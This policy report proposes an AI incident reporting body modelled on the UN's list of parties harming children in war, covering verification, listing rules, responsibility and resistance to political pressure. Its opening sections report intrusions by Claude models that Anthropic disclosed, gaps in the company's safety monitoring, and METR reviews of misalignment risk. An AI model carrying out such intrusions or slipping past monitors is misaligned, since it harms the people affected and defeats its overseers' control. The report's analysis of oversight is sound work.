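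A company searching its own records can miss incidents in good faith. In July, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by Claude models after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had accidentally missed another set. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for the non-profit METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

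The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic was searching its own records and using its own model to review the behaviour of its models. If Claude fails to recognise some kinds of misconduct, having it read more transcripts would not fix that. Asking outsiders for help proved useful even before METR reached any conclusion, because preparing the files exposed the gap.

A monitoring failure can affect several documents in the same way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts content, for example by flagging dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. During those months, a safety report and a list of blocked requests could both have looked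 reassuring because neither included what the classifier had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of one of its risk assessments. This review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Better evidence comes from people who hold separate records. In the Hugging Face breach, the victim and OpenAI each had their own computer systems, so investigators could compare the two. For the Mythos 5 incident, the UK institute ran the test itself and published its own report alongside Anthropic's analysis. An outside team can also re-examine a company's records, as two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did after the Hugging Face breach for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Such a team can interpret the company's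 logs independently, but it cannot find what was never logged.

### What confidential access changes

Much of the evidence in AI cases will never become public, so readers will have to rely on someone who has seen it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments show what such access can add. The reviews concern possible future disasters rather than a past incident, but they involve the same problem of checking a company's private evidence.

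*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the internal version of the August report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They thought so mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not the company's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

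The access therefore changed the reasons for the conclusion more than the conclusion itself. Those reasons matter because the models' limited abilities will no longer keep the risk low once the models improve, and the monitoring will then have to work. Someone who had read only the public version could have agreed that the risk was low but trusted the monitoring too much.

The check was still light because Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report. In UN terms, this is like reading one party's account carefully without interviewing anyone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change before publication. Earlier in the year, METR had more material for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version, a draft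 internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic has since opened up further, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, with no company veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In November, METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

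This fuller access left readers with less evidence to check for themselves. METR disclosed in its accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company that gives up its veto can therefore still control much of what the public sees.

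An AI reporting body should publish a similar table and state whether each finding depends on evidence that readers cannot see. It should also have a second team examine the secret evidence separately. METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so two competent teams might disagree about it. A company could ask the body to withhold a trade secret but should have no right to block or rewrite a finding.

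### Checking the late ambulances

In the hypothetical ambulance case, 40 reports attribute delays to an AI dispatch agent, and nine of the patients died. Country B orders the dispatch company and the agent's developer to preserve their records as soon as the first credible report arrives.

Investigators collect the agent's logs, the exact version of the agent that was running, recordings of the emergency calls and the ambulances' satellite positions. They interview families, ambulance crews and the dispatchers on duty. The telephone network recorded when each call began, and the hospitals recorded when the patients arrived. Neither record depends on the dispatch company, so investigators can use the two together to check the length of each delay.

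The investigators then replay each call 50 times in a simulation, using the version that was running and the one before it. They find that the latest update often makes the agent treat an ambulance as busy for several minutes after its crew has finished a job. In the same situations, the older version usually sends a closer ambulance. The logs show which patients this fault affected.

A report counts as verified only if the agent delayed the ambulance and the delay contributed to any injury or death it describes. The investigators sort the 40 reports as follows.

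| Result | Reports | Deaths among them | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 18 | 4 | The evidence shows both the agent's delay and its part in any harm |
| Alleged | 14 | 5 | The account is credible, but part of the evidence is missing or unclear |
| Rejected | 8 | 0 | The evidence shows that the agent did not cause the delay |

In the four verified deaths, doctors with no ties to either company conclude that the patients would probably have survived if the closer ambulance had come. Three of the five alleged deaths also involve a proven delay by the agent, but the doctors cannot tell whether a faster ambulance would have saved the patient. The record should list the delay in those three cases as verified and its role in the death as alleged. In the other two cases, the agent's logs for that night are missing.

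Five of the eight rejected reports concern calls in which a human dispatcher chose the ambulance. In the other three, the agent sent the nearest ambulance at once, but a closed road delayed it. The families may be right that help came late. They should get an explanation, and the investigators should reopen a case if someone brings new evidence.

The investigators can only partly settle who was responsible. The developer's records show that its update introduced the fault, but not whether the dispatch company knew about the delays and kept using the agent, so the company's role remains under investigation. For now, the public record should list four verified deaths and five alleged ones. If the missing logs turn up in a backup and show the same fault, the doctors can review those two deaths, and the record should show the date of any change.

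## Deciding whom to name publicly

A reporting body can verify a harm and identify who was responsible without putting them on a public list. Listing is a separate decision because it marks a party as needing outside pressure to change. The UN's written criteria for listing leave a great deal to one person's judgement.

### What the UN's criteria require

In the UN mechanism, the Secretary-General decides which parties to name. According to Watchlist's *Listing and De-listing Parties to Conflict*, a factsheet for charities, the UN alone counts the verified cases and judges whether they meet the threshold for a listing.

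The threshold varies because the Security Council added the five grounds between 2001 and 2015 and worded them differently. In Resolution 1379, the Council asked for a list of parties that recruit or use children and did not mention a pattern. Read literally, the resolution would let the UN list a militia for making one boy carry ammunition. In practice the UN looks for more than a single case. In 2025 it verified one case of recruitment by the Congolese army and one by the Haitian police, and listed neither force for recruitment.

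The Council asked for the listing of parties that engage in "patterns" of killing, maiming or sexual violence. The Secretary-General's 2010 report explained that a pattern implies a "methodical plan", "a system" and multiple victims. Attacks on schools and hospitals must be "recurrent", meaning that there must be several. The 2012 report counts direct attacks, looting, and indiscriminate attacks that damage a building, stop it from working or put children at risk. Occupation of a school by soldiers does not alone trigger a listing, because international law does not always forbid it.

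Neither word comes with a number. "Recurrent" would suit AI better, since hardly any accident involves a methodical plan.

Each listing also covers only particular violations in a particular place. Israeli forces are listed for killing and maiming children in Israel and the Palestinian territories, but not in Lebanon. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that 17 non-governmental organisations asked the Secretary-General in May 2026 to apply the criteria consistently to all parties. Their *2026 Open Letter Calling for a Complete and Accurate List of Perpetrators* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2026) requested a listing for Lebanon, but the Secretary-General issued a warning instead.

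### Who is on the 2026 list

The nine state entries cover forces from eight nations.

| State force | Grounds for listing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Armed Forces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Sexual violence |
| Israeli armed and security forces | Killing and maiming; attacks on schools and hospitals |
| Myanmar armed forces and affiliated militias | All five grounds |
| Russian armed forces, in Ukraine | Killing and maiming; attacks on schools and hospitals |
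| Somali National Army | Killing and maiming; sexual violence |
| Somali Police Force | Killing and maiming; sexual violence |
| South Sudan People's Defence Forces | Recruitment; killing and maiming; sexual violence; abduction |
| Sudanese Armed Forces | Killing and maiming; attacks on schools and hospitals |
| Syrian government forces | Recruitment; killing and maiming |

The other 67 entries are armed groups. Of these, 61 are listed for recruitment, compared with only three of the nine state forces. Eight of the nine state forces are listed for killing and maiming, compared with fewer than half of the armed groups. Disputes over what counts as a pattern of killing therefore largely concern governments.

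The imbalance between 67 and nine does not by itself show bias, because one war can involve dozens of armed groups but only one or two armies. The Democratic Republic of the Congo alone accounts for 17 of the 67 armed groups. A fair test for bias has to compare parties that did similar things.

### An independent review of ten years of listings

Four specialists attempted that test in *Keeping the Promise*, a review published in March 2021: Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide; Yanghee Lee, who had chaired the UN's expert committee on children's rights; Benyam Dawit Mezmur, a law professor who had covered children in war for the committee's African counterpart; and Allan Rock, a former Canadian ambassador to the UN. They compared the UN's figures for 2010 to 2020 with its annual lists. According to Sharing4Good's summary of the review, also titled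 *Keeping the Promise* (2021), they judged each decision against the Council's resolutions and the Secretary-General's stated criteria.

Watchlist's *UN Framework to Protect Children in War “Seriously Undermined”* (2021) reports that at least eight parties, six of them government forces, had killed or maimed more than 100 children in a single year without appearing on the UN's list for it. The Afghan security forces killed or maimed 4,046 children between 2014 and 2020 and never appeared on the list for that violation. The Daily Journal names the other five government forces as the international forces in Afghanistan, the Israeli forces, the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, and the Congolese and Nigerian forces. The two armed groups were affiliates of Islamic State in Afghanistan and of the Free Syrian Army.

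Human Rights Watch summarised the pattern by saying that government forces were far more likely than armed groups to escape listing. But three of the four parties that the review found unlisted after more than 200 cases of recruitment were rebel groups. The reviewers also objected to three removals from the list as premature.

UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric replied that the Secretary-General stood by the annual report's conclusions and that action plans had changed behaviour in some places, but neither point explains the Afghan omission.

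There are two reasons for caution about the review. Watchlist, which convened the group, campaigns for a stricter list. Also, only unlawful killings count towards a listing, so the number of children an army has killed cannot prove on its own that the UN should have listed it. The reviewers' comparison in Somalia avoids the second problem, because rape is always unlawful. The armed group Al-Shabaab was on the list for sexual violence and the Somali army was not, although the army had a comparable number of cases, and in some years more. These figures came from the UN itself, so it would be hard for the UN to dismiss them as exaggerated.

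Some of these gaps have since closed. By 2026 the list included the Somali army for sexual violence, Israeli forces for killing and maiming, and Myanmar's military for recruitment. The Congolese army, which the reviewers wanted listed for killing and maiming in 2018, has still received only a warning.

### The gap in the 2026 figures

The United Nations figures for 2025 allow a similar comparison. The table shows every party with more than 50 verified child casualties that the UN either newly listed for killing and maiming or did not list for that violation.

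| Party | Children killed or maimed in 2025 | UN decision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli forces, in Lebanon | 143 | Warning |
| Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North, al-Hilu faction | 129 | Listed |
| Pakistani forces, in Afghanistan | 103 | Neither |
| Congolese armed forces | 100 | Warning |
| Islamic State Sahel Province, in Niger | 90 | Listed |
| Yemeni armed forces and affiliated groups | 80 | Neither |
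| Haitian National Police | 76 | Warning |
| Israeli settlers | 75 | Warning |
| Malian armed forces | 72 | Neither |
| Gran Grif, a Haitian gang | 68 | Listed |
| Nyatura, a Congolese armed group | 66 | Neither |
| Kraze Barye, a Haitian gang | 62 | Listed |
| US-authorised air strikes, in Yemen | 57 | Neither |

All four new listings are armed groups, while seven of the nine omissions are government forces or strikes that a government authorised. Haiti is the hardest case to explain, because its police killed or maimed more children than either of the two gangs. The UN does not explain this choice in the annual report, but it may have judged that some police operations were lawful, or it may have had evidence about the gangs from earlier years.

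Watchlist drew attention to Pakistan, the American-authorised strikes and Yemen. It complained that the UN had verified 135 cases of recruitment by Yemeni government and affiliated forces but had not relisted the Yemeni armed forces, which it removed from the list in 2022. The case for relisting them is less clear than that total suggests, because the UN attributed only 29 of the 135 cases to the armed forces by name, and the country's pro-government militias are already listed for recruitment.

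Some armed groups are also missing from the list. The Mouvement national congolais recruited 173 children in 2025, more than any other party in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it is not listed. Political influence may explain some omissions, but it seems unlikely to explain this one.

### Would a number be fairer?

When it recommends which parties to list, Watchlist's *A Credible List* (2021) pays particular attention to those with 10 or more verified cases of recruitment, sexual violence, or attacks on schools and hospitals in a year. The figure is 20 for killing and maiming, and for abduction. The threshold is lower for sexual violence because such cases are notoriously hard to verify, and for attacks on schools and hospitals because a single attack often affects dozens of children. Watchlist recommends listing any party that exceeds a threshold two years running.

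Watchlist says these figures should not trigger a listing automatically, and it recommends further investigation where the evidence is worrying but insufficient. Watchlist's *A Credible List* (2026) recommended eight listings or relistings and 23 further investigations.

Every party in the table above passed 20 in 2025. Under a numerical rule, the UN would therefore have treated the Haitian police and gangs alike, at least for that year. Parties would also know in advance what to expect, and anyone could check whether the UN had followed the rule.

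The two-year condition reduces the influence of chance. Suppose a company's products cause an average of eight serious harms a year, and the harms occur independently. The company would reach 10 by chance in about 28% of years, but it would do so in both years of a two-year period only about 8% of the time.

Fixed thresholds have problems too. They count only verified cases, so a party can stay under the limit by keeping monitors out. They also favour small groups. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the UN attributed 325 cases of recruitment to 47 smaller parties, about seven each on average. Most of these parties would fall below Watchlist's threshold, although together they recruited nearly twice as many children as the largest recruiter.

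Company size would distort an AI list even more. Imagine three developers:

| Invented developer | Users | Verified serious harms in a year | Harms per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 million | 20 | 0.1 |
| Small | 50,000 | 3 | 60 |
| Tiny | 5,000 | 1 | 200 |

Only the large developer would meet a threshold of 10, though its product has by far the lowest rate of harm. A threshold based on rates would put the tiny developer at the top because of a single event. Rates also ignore what people use a product for. An agent that dispatches ambulances can endanger someone on every call, while people may use a chatbot mostly for homework and recipes. The companies would also supply the user numbers needed to calculate the rates.

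Waiting two years makes little sense for software either, because one faulty update can hurt dozens of people in a week, and the developer may have replaced the model long before the two years are up.

### A listing rule for AI

A numerical threshold works better for triggering a review than for deciding whom to list. The rules could require the reporting body to review every verified death, and every fault that caused 10 or more other verified serious harms within a year. After each review, the body would publish its decision to list the party, warn it, or do neither. These figures are only a starting point, but with any published threshold, the body would have to explain why it did not list a party that met it.

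Whether to name a party should depend on what it did. The body would first need a verified finding that the party's decision or failure contributed to a reportable harm. One harm would be enough for a listing if the party caused it deliberately or concealed it. An accident would lead to a listing only if the harm continued after the party had received a credible warning and failed to take reasonable steps. This adapts the UN's "recurrent" standard to count failures to respond instead of victims.

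A company that promptly reports and fixes an honest mistake would stay off the list, which gives companies a reason to report. The harm would still remain in the public record. A near miss would lead to a listing only if the company lied about it.

A company might exploit the word "warning" by leaving complaints unread so that it could claim not to have known. A warning should therefore count once it reaches any channel the company offers for reporting problems, whether or not an employee opens it.

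Some people will reasonably find this rule too lenient, because a careless company could kill several people with its first mistake and stay off the list. But the record would still show the deaths and the company's role in them, and national courts could still punish the carelessness.

### Developer, deployer, model or agency?

The UN lists organisations, which can sign an action plan, and defines them fairly narrowly. For instance, the Somali army and the Somali police have separate entries. The UN can also hold two parties responsible for the same violation. In Myanmar, it attributed 25 cases of recruitment jointly to the military and the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army.

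An AI list should likewise name the organisation whose conduct met the rule for listing. It should name the developer if the developer left a known fault in its product, and the deployer if the deployer ignored warnings, gave an agent unsafe permissions or failed to supervise it. If both are at fault, it should name both. If a welfare office keeps using a system that wrongly cuts off people's income, the list should name the office, not the whole country.

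The model should not be the listed party, because it cannot agree to a corrective plan and its developer could retire it and sell something similar under a new name. But each entry should identify the model and version, so that other customers can check whether they are using it.

The UN's wording on Yemen is an example to avoid. The annual report attributes 57 child casualties to "United States of America-authorized air strikes", which names an action, whereas most of its other attributions name a force. An AI incident entry would have the same flaw if it attributed the harm to "a software malfunction" without naming the company that ignored the malfunction.

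The list also needs a rule for mergers and closures. The UN removed the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in 2026 because it had dissolved and its members had joined the government's forces. In the same report, the Secretary-General expressed concern about integrating members of listed groups without information on how past violations would be addressed. The UN handled the former opposition Syrian National Army better, by adding it to the government forces' entry. If one AI company buys another and keeps selling the product that caused the harm, the entry should pass to the buyer.

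### Notice, reply and correction

The Secretary-General's public warnings give some parties a year's notice. In 2026 the warnings covered the Congolese army, the Haitian police and a Haitian security task force, Israeli settler groups, and Israeli forces in Lebanon. No rebel group or gang received one. An AI body should give every party the same notice, whether it is a government, a large developer or a small start-up.

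A year would be too long when a dangerous product is still in use. A party could instead have 21 days to read a confidential draft, point out factual errors and supply more evidence. It could also write a reply of up to 500 words, which the body would publish beside the entry after removing anything dangerous or private. The party could not veto the listing or delay it by staying silent. Safety alerts would go out immediately, because warning hospitals about a product does not require deciding who is to blame.

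The body should publish reasons for every decision, including decisions not to list. The UN explained why it added three Haitian gangs in a single sentence that gives the grounds for each. A page on each case would be enough to state the verified facts, the warnings the party had received, what it did about them, and any evidence the public cannot see. Under this rule, the UN would have to explain why it treated the Haitian police differently from the gangs.

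Corrections need a separate process from negotiated removal. If new evidence shows a company had no part in the harm, the body should remove its name at once, without asking for a corrective plan. It should date the correction, display it as prominently as the original entry and tell everyone who received the first notice. Victims and their families should be able to challenge an omission just as a company can challenge a listing.

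### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are harder to deal with because the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model. The developer usually has no logs of what people do with it and cannot recall the copies.

Investigators should start by testing the original model and the altered version under the conditions of the incident. If both behave dangerously, the fault probably came from the developer. If only the altered version does, the fault more likely came from whoever altered it. A deployer that chose an unsuitable model for a hospital could be responsible in either case.

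A developer may still belong on the list when somebody else removes a safeguard from its model. If the developer's own tests before release showed that users could easily remove the safeguard and get serious help with a weapon, its decision to release the weights contributed to any harm that followed. The tests would count as a credible warning. But a developer that had no such warning when it released a general-purpose model should not be listed because a stranger later trained the model to commit fraud.

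After releasing a model for download, a developer could reasonably be expected to publish a warning, release a corrected version and ask the sites that host the old one to take it down. It could not withdraw a copy on someone's laptop, as it could a model that runs only on its own servers, and the body should not list the developer for failing to do so. If investigators cannot identify the person who altered or used the model, they should record that and still describe what they know about the model.

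These rules may make open-weight developers look safer than they are, because many harms could not be traced to them. Comparing the number of listings for open and closed models would therefore reveal little about which kind is safer.

### Whom to name for the late ambulances

In the invented ambulance case, investigators have verified 18 of the 40 reports, including four deaths, and traced the fault to the developer's update. They do not know whether the dispatch company was aware of the delays.

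The four deaths trigger a review. Suppose the developer's records then show that, eight days after the update, an ambulance service in a fourth country, D, told the developer's support desk that the agent was treating free ambulances as busy. The developer scheduled a fix for its next quarterly release and told no other customer. Thirteen of the 18 verified reports, including three of the four deaths, came after that complaint.

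The reporting body sends the developer a draft entry. In its reply, the developer argues that the agent handled thousands of calls correctly that month, and shows that the draft gives the wrong date for the update's arrival in country C. The body corrects the date and publishes the reply, but it does not change its decision, because the rule concerns what the developer did after the complaint. The developer could have warned its customers that day.

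The developer therefore goes on the list for serious harm that continued after a credible warning. The entry names the agent and the faulty version, and reports four verified deaths, three of them after the warning. It keeps the five alleged deaths separate and does not use them as grounds for the listing.

The dispatch company stays off the list for now. The public record lists it as the deployer, with its role still under investigation and a date for the next decision. If its dispatchers had told their managers about the delays and the managers had done nothing, the company would get its own draft entry and 21 days to reply. Country B's health ministry also stays off the list, because investigators have no evidence that anyone warned it, and the fact that the company worked in the country is not enough to list the ministry.

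## Keeping decisions free from political and financial pressure

Fair listing rules are of little use if a powerful party can get its name removed. Governments have lobbied the UN over its list for years, and in 2016 the Secretary-General admitted that a threat to cut aid money had changed his decision. An AI reporting body would face similar pressure from governments and from the companies that hold most of its evidence.

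### 2015: a recommendation nobody was meant to see

The Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict recommends which parties to list, and the Secretary-General decides. In 2015 Leila Zerrougui, who then held the post, sent Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon a draft that listed both the Israeli army and Hamas. The draft followed the 2014 war in Gaza, in which 540 Palestinian children died. Ban left both parties off the list. Nichols and Charbonneau reported for Reuters that UN sources called this unusual.

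The evidence suggests that outside pressure caused the decision to leave Israel and Hamas off the list, but it is incomplete. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had asked Ban not to include Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN's Ban leaves Israel, Hamas off children's rights blacklist but slams IDF*. DW's *Israel, Hamas left off UN children's rights blacklist* (2015) cited a report in the newspaper Haaretz of "intense pressure" from Israel and Washington. But UN officials spoke of differences of opinion over the listing, according to Israel Hayom's *UN keeps Israel, Hamas off children's rights blacklist*. A news report republished by GCPEA, a coalition that campaigns against attacks on education, quoted Ban's spokesman as calling it a difficult decision that followed internal consultation.

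Ban may have sincerely disagreed with Zerrougui, but he did not publish an explanation. Without one, the omission is hard to understand, because his report described the effect of Israel's operations on children as "unprecedented and unacceptable" in scale. The public learned of Zerrougui's recommendation only because officials leaked it.

### 2016: four days on the list

On 2 June 2016, the UN published a list that included the Saudi-led coalition, which was bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen. According to The Intercept's *U.N. Chief Admits He Removed Saudi Arabia From Child-Killer List*, the UN had recorded 785 child deaths and 1,168 child injuries in Yemen in 2015 and attributed 60% of the combined total to the coalition. DW's *UN pulls Saudi-led Yemen forces from blacklist* (2016) gives the coalition's share as 510 children killed and 667 wounded.

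On Monday 6 June, after a Saudi complaint, Ban removed the coalition from the list while the UN and the coalition jointly reviewed the cases. He explained his reasons to reporters three days later, as recorded in the United Nations' *Content of report on conflict-affected children 'will not change,' asserts Ban* (2016). He said someone had suggested to him that countries might stop funding UN programmes, and he had weighed the risk that "millions of other children would suffer grievously" if they did. He called undue pressure from governments unacceptable, but did not name the country that had applied it.

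The Saudi ambassador, Abdallah al-Mouallimi, spoke to reporters minutes later. He denied using threats, though The Intercept quotes him as adding that a listing would "obviously have an impact on our relations with the U.N." He also complained that the UN had not consulted Saudi Arabia before publishing, according to WGBH (2016). Ban described the removal as temporary, but DW's *Ban chides Saudi Arabia over blacklist pressure* (2016) reported that Mouallimi called it "final, irreversible and unconditional".

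The prospect of losing money almost certainly changed the decision, because the person who made the decision said so. The evidence about who made the threat is weaker, since it comes from anonymous sources and Saudi Arabia denied making it. Saudi Arabia certainly gave enough money to make such a threat. In 2014 it had given the UN $500 million for displaced Iraqis, the largest single humanitarian donation the organisation had received, and it had become the third-largest donor to the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

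The official record mentions none of this. A one-sentence United Nations addendum of 24 June removes the coalition "pending review" and gives no reason.

Ban's choice is easier to defend than his critics allowed. Listing carries no automatic penalty, whereas aid cuts could have hurt children within weeks. The complaint removed a name from the list, but the casualty figures stayed in the public report. Still, giving way showed every other donor that a threat could work. Sarah Leah Whitson of Human Rights Watch said it was scandalous that a country could get off the list if it was loud and rich enough.

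Ban also mentioned that some governments objected to appearing on the same list as terrorist groups. The UN was considering other ways to list governments.

### 2017: a proposed freeze and a milder section

António Guterres succeeded Ban in January 2017. That June, 41 organisations protested against his reported plan to "freeze" the list by adding no new parties that year. According to their letter, Human Rights Watch's *An Open Letter to UN Secretary-General António Guterres* (2017), he was considering the freeze partly to allow more time for talks with parties that were listed or might be. The organisations replied that after fifteen years of lists, armies already knew what could get them listed. A freeze would presumably have kept the coalition off, since Ban had already removed it.

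Senior UN officials also suggested dropping the list altogether and encouraging countries to write national plans for protecting children, according to PassBlue's *Saudis Dispute Casualty Numbers in New UN Report on Children in War* (2017). The UN report was months late by then, and Saudi diplomats were disputing its data.

In the end Guterres kept the list and put the coalition back on it in October 2017 for killing or injuring 683 children and for attacking schools and hospitals. But he also divided the list into section A, for parties that had not taken adequate steps to protect children, and section B, for parties that had taken some. The coalition was the only party in Yemen placed in section B, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Joint NGO Letter to the UN Secretary-General*. UN officials had shown Saudi Arabia the list months earlier to avoid another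 public row, and Guterres telephoned King Salman before releasing it, according to DW's *UN blacklists Saudi-led coalition for child deaths in Yemen* (2017). Mouallimi still called the report "inaccurate and misleading".

There is a good argument for dividing the list into two sections, because a party can then gain from making an effort before it has solved the whole problem. But Guterres introduced the sections in the year he had to decide what to do about Saudi Arabia, so it was hard to see them as a neutral reform.

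### 2020: off the list with 222 casualties

In 2018 Guterres stopped listing the coalition for attacks on schools and hospitals, although the UN had documented 19 such attacks in the previous year, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Chief’s ‘List of Shame’ Drops Saudi-Led Coalition* (2020). In June 2020 he also stopped listing it for killing and maiming, which took it off the list completely.

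| Year of the harm | Children the UN found the coalition had killed or injured | What the UN then did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,177 | Listed it, and removed it four days later |
| 2016 | 683 | Listed it in the milder section |
| 2019 | 222 | Removed it from the list |
| 2020 | 194 | Did not put it back |

The United Nations (2020) attributed the removal to a "sustained significant decrease" in casualties from air strikes and to a programme of protective measures that the coalition had agreed to carry out. It promised twelve months of monitoring and said it would relist the coalition if it failed to keep its commitments. According to the Associated Press (2020), Virginia Gamba, who had replaced Zerrougui, told reporters that air strikes had caused about 1,700 child casualties in Yemen around five years earlier and 171 in 2019. When asked whether the UN had come under pressure, she answered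 "absolutely not", according to Reuters' *Saudi-led coalition in Yemen taken off UN blacklist* (2020).

Casualties did fall, but under the UN's 2010 criteria, a party leaves the list only once the UN has verified that it has stopped the violations completely for at least one reporting cycle. In their letter published by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2021), 18 organisations argued that the coalition had not met this test. They added that a coalition air strike killed four children on the day the UN published the 2020 report. The coalition harmed another 194 children that year, according to Save the Children's *Saudi-led coalition gets a free pass to destroy children’s lives in Yemen*, and the UN left it off the list again in 2021.

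Nobody has produced evidence of a threat in 2020 like the one Ban described. Guterres may have decided that rewarding progress would save more children than insisting on zero casualties, which an air force at war is unlikely to reach. In that case he should have changed the rule openly and applied it to everyone. The same report stopped listing Myanmar's army for recruiting children and added no new parties to the list. Guterres attributed the delay in examining Israel's case to its repeated elections and the pandemic.

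### Russia and Israel join the list

The UN did later list powerful states. In June 2023 it listed Russian forces, the first time it had named the armed forces of a permanent member of the Security Council. For 2022, the UN attributed 136 killings of children and 480 attacks on schools and hospitals in Ukraine to Russian forces and their allies.

According to the United Nations' *Highest-Ever Number of Violations against Children Verified in 2022* (2023), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that Western media were running a "dirty information campaign" and that Secretary-General Guterres had contributed to it. He complained that the UN had ignored Russia's requests for clarification and had listed neither Ukraine nor the United States. His point about Ukraine deserves an answer, because the UN had attributed 80 child deaths, 175 maimings and 212 attacks on schools and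 hospitals to Ukrainian forces, and Guterres gave them only a warning. Other critics thought the UN had been too lenient with Russia. Johnson (2023) objected that the Secretary-General's report gave Russia credit for protective measures it had not yet taken.

Israel stayed off the list that year, although Guterres had warned in 2022 that he should list Israeli forces if the violence of 2021 were repeated without meaningful improvement. Israeli forces killed 78 Palestinian children and injured 982 in 2021, more casualties than any other party in the report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Chief Leaves Child Rights Violators Off ‘List of Shame’*. In 2022 they killed 42 and maimed 370. Gamba explained that there had been fewer air strikes and that Israel had written to her about preventive measures. But according to Security Council Report, Israel had also reportedly challenged the data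 before publication, and its ambassador had suggested in an interview that Israel might stop cooperating with some UN agencies if the UN listed its forces.

The UN listed Israel's forces in June 2024, after the war in Gaza had begun. Israel cut ties with the Special Representative's office the same month (JNS's *Israel cuts ties with three more UN bodies*). In January 2026, Israel's foreign ministry said it was leaving the office because of the listing and complained that Israel was the only democracy on the list (IntelliNews' *Israel to withdraw from seven UN agencies, alleging bias*). Four months later, Israel froze relations with Guterres's office over a separate UN list on sexual violence in war (L'Orient Today's *Israel suspends relations with UN secretary-general*).

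### Why the UN stopped giving way

The scale of the harm probably explains part of the change on Israel, since the war that began in October 2023 killed far more children than earlier ones. But scale can't be the only reason, because the UN listed Russia for 136 killings and listed nobody for the 2014 war in Gaza, in which 540 children died.

Russia also had less UN funding that it could threaten to withdraw. It gives little to UN humanitarian programmes, and many of the largest donor governments were supporting Ukraine. This may have made Russia easier to list than Saudi Arabia, even though Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

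By 2022, Guterres had also started his second term, so he no longer needed the permanent members' consent to get one. But Ban was in his second term too when he gave way in 2015 and 2016, so job security alone did not make him independent.

Public criticism may have helped. The 2021 independent review documented the UN's double standards, and Guterres's warning to Israel committed him to a position that journalists could later quote. Nobody outside the UN can tell how much each of these factors mattered. Still, the listings of Russia and Israel show that a powerful government cannot always stay off the list.

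### What the listings cost

The purpose of the list is negotiation, and Israel's break with the Special Representative made that harder. But the monitoring continued, as the verified figures for 2025 show.

The largest known financial loss came from the United States. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop participating in or funding the Special Representative's office, as far as the law allowed. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers 66 bodies, including the UN's climate panel and an advisory committee on cotton. It describes them all as contrary to American interests and makes no specific complaint about the office, so the withdrawal should not be attributed entirely to the listing of Israel. In June the American representative told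 the Security Council that the latest annual report had reinforced the decision by equating US forces with the Houthis, according to the United Nations summary of the debate.

The UN lost the money even though it had never listed American forces, which is a good reason not to rely on leniency to protect a budget.

### Five routes of pressure

These episodes suggest five ways to influence a listing. The safeguards below are proposals for an AI reporting body, and each has a weakness.

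| Route | Example from the UN | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The threat to aid programmes in 2016 | Assessed funding, meaning compulsory shares set by a formula | A government can refuse to pay, or threaten something else |
| Access | Israel's break with the Special Representative | Published reasons for each unverified case, naming anyone who refused access | Criticising a refusal does not produce the missing evidence |
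| Appointments | The permanent members' power over a Secretary-General's second term | An independent panel whose members serve one term | Whoever chooses the panel can choose friends |
| The final editor | Ban's override of Zerrougui in 2015 | A public record of overrides | Officials can drop a name before anyone formally recommends it |
| Private review | Saudi Arabia's early view of the 2017 list | A fixed publication date | A party can send a mass of new evidence just before the deadline |

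Assessed funding, the most popular of these ideas, would not have helped Ban, because the 2016 threat was to food and refugee programmes, not to the budget for monitoring violations against children. Ban was vulnerable because he was responsible for both the programmes and the monitoring. He told reporters that he had to keep the UN's humanitarian operations going, and that "you cannot burn down the whole house" over one list (United Nations, *UN / BAN KI-MOON*, 2016). The person who decides on AI listings should therefore not also run programmes that a listed government pays for.

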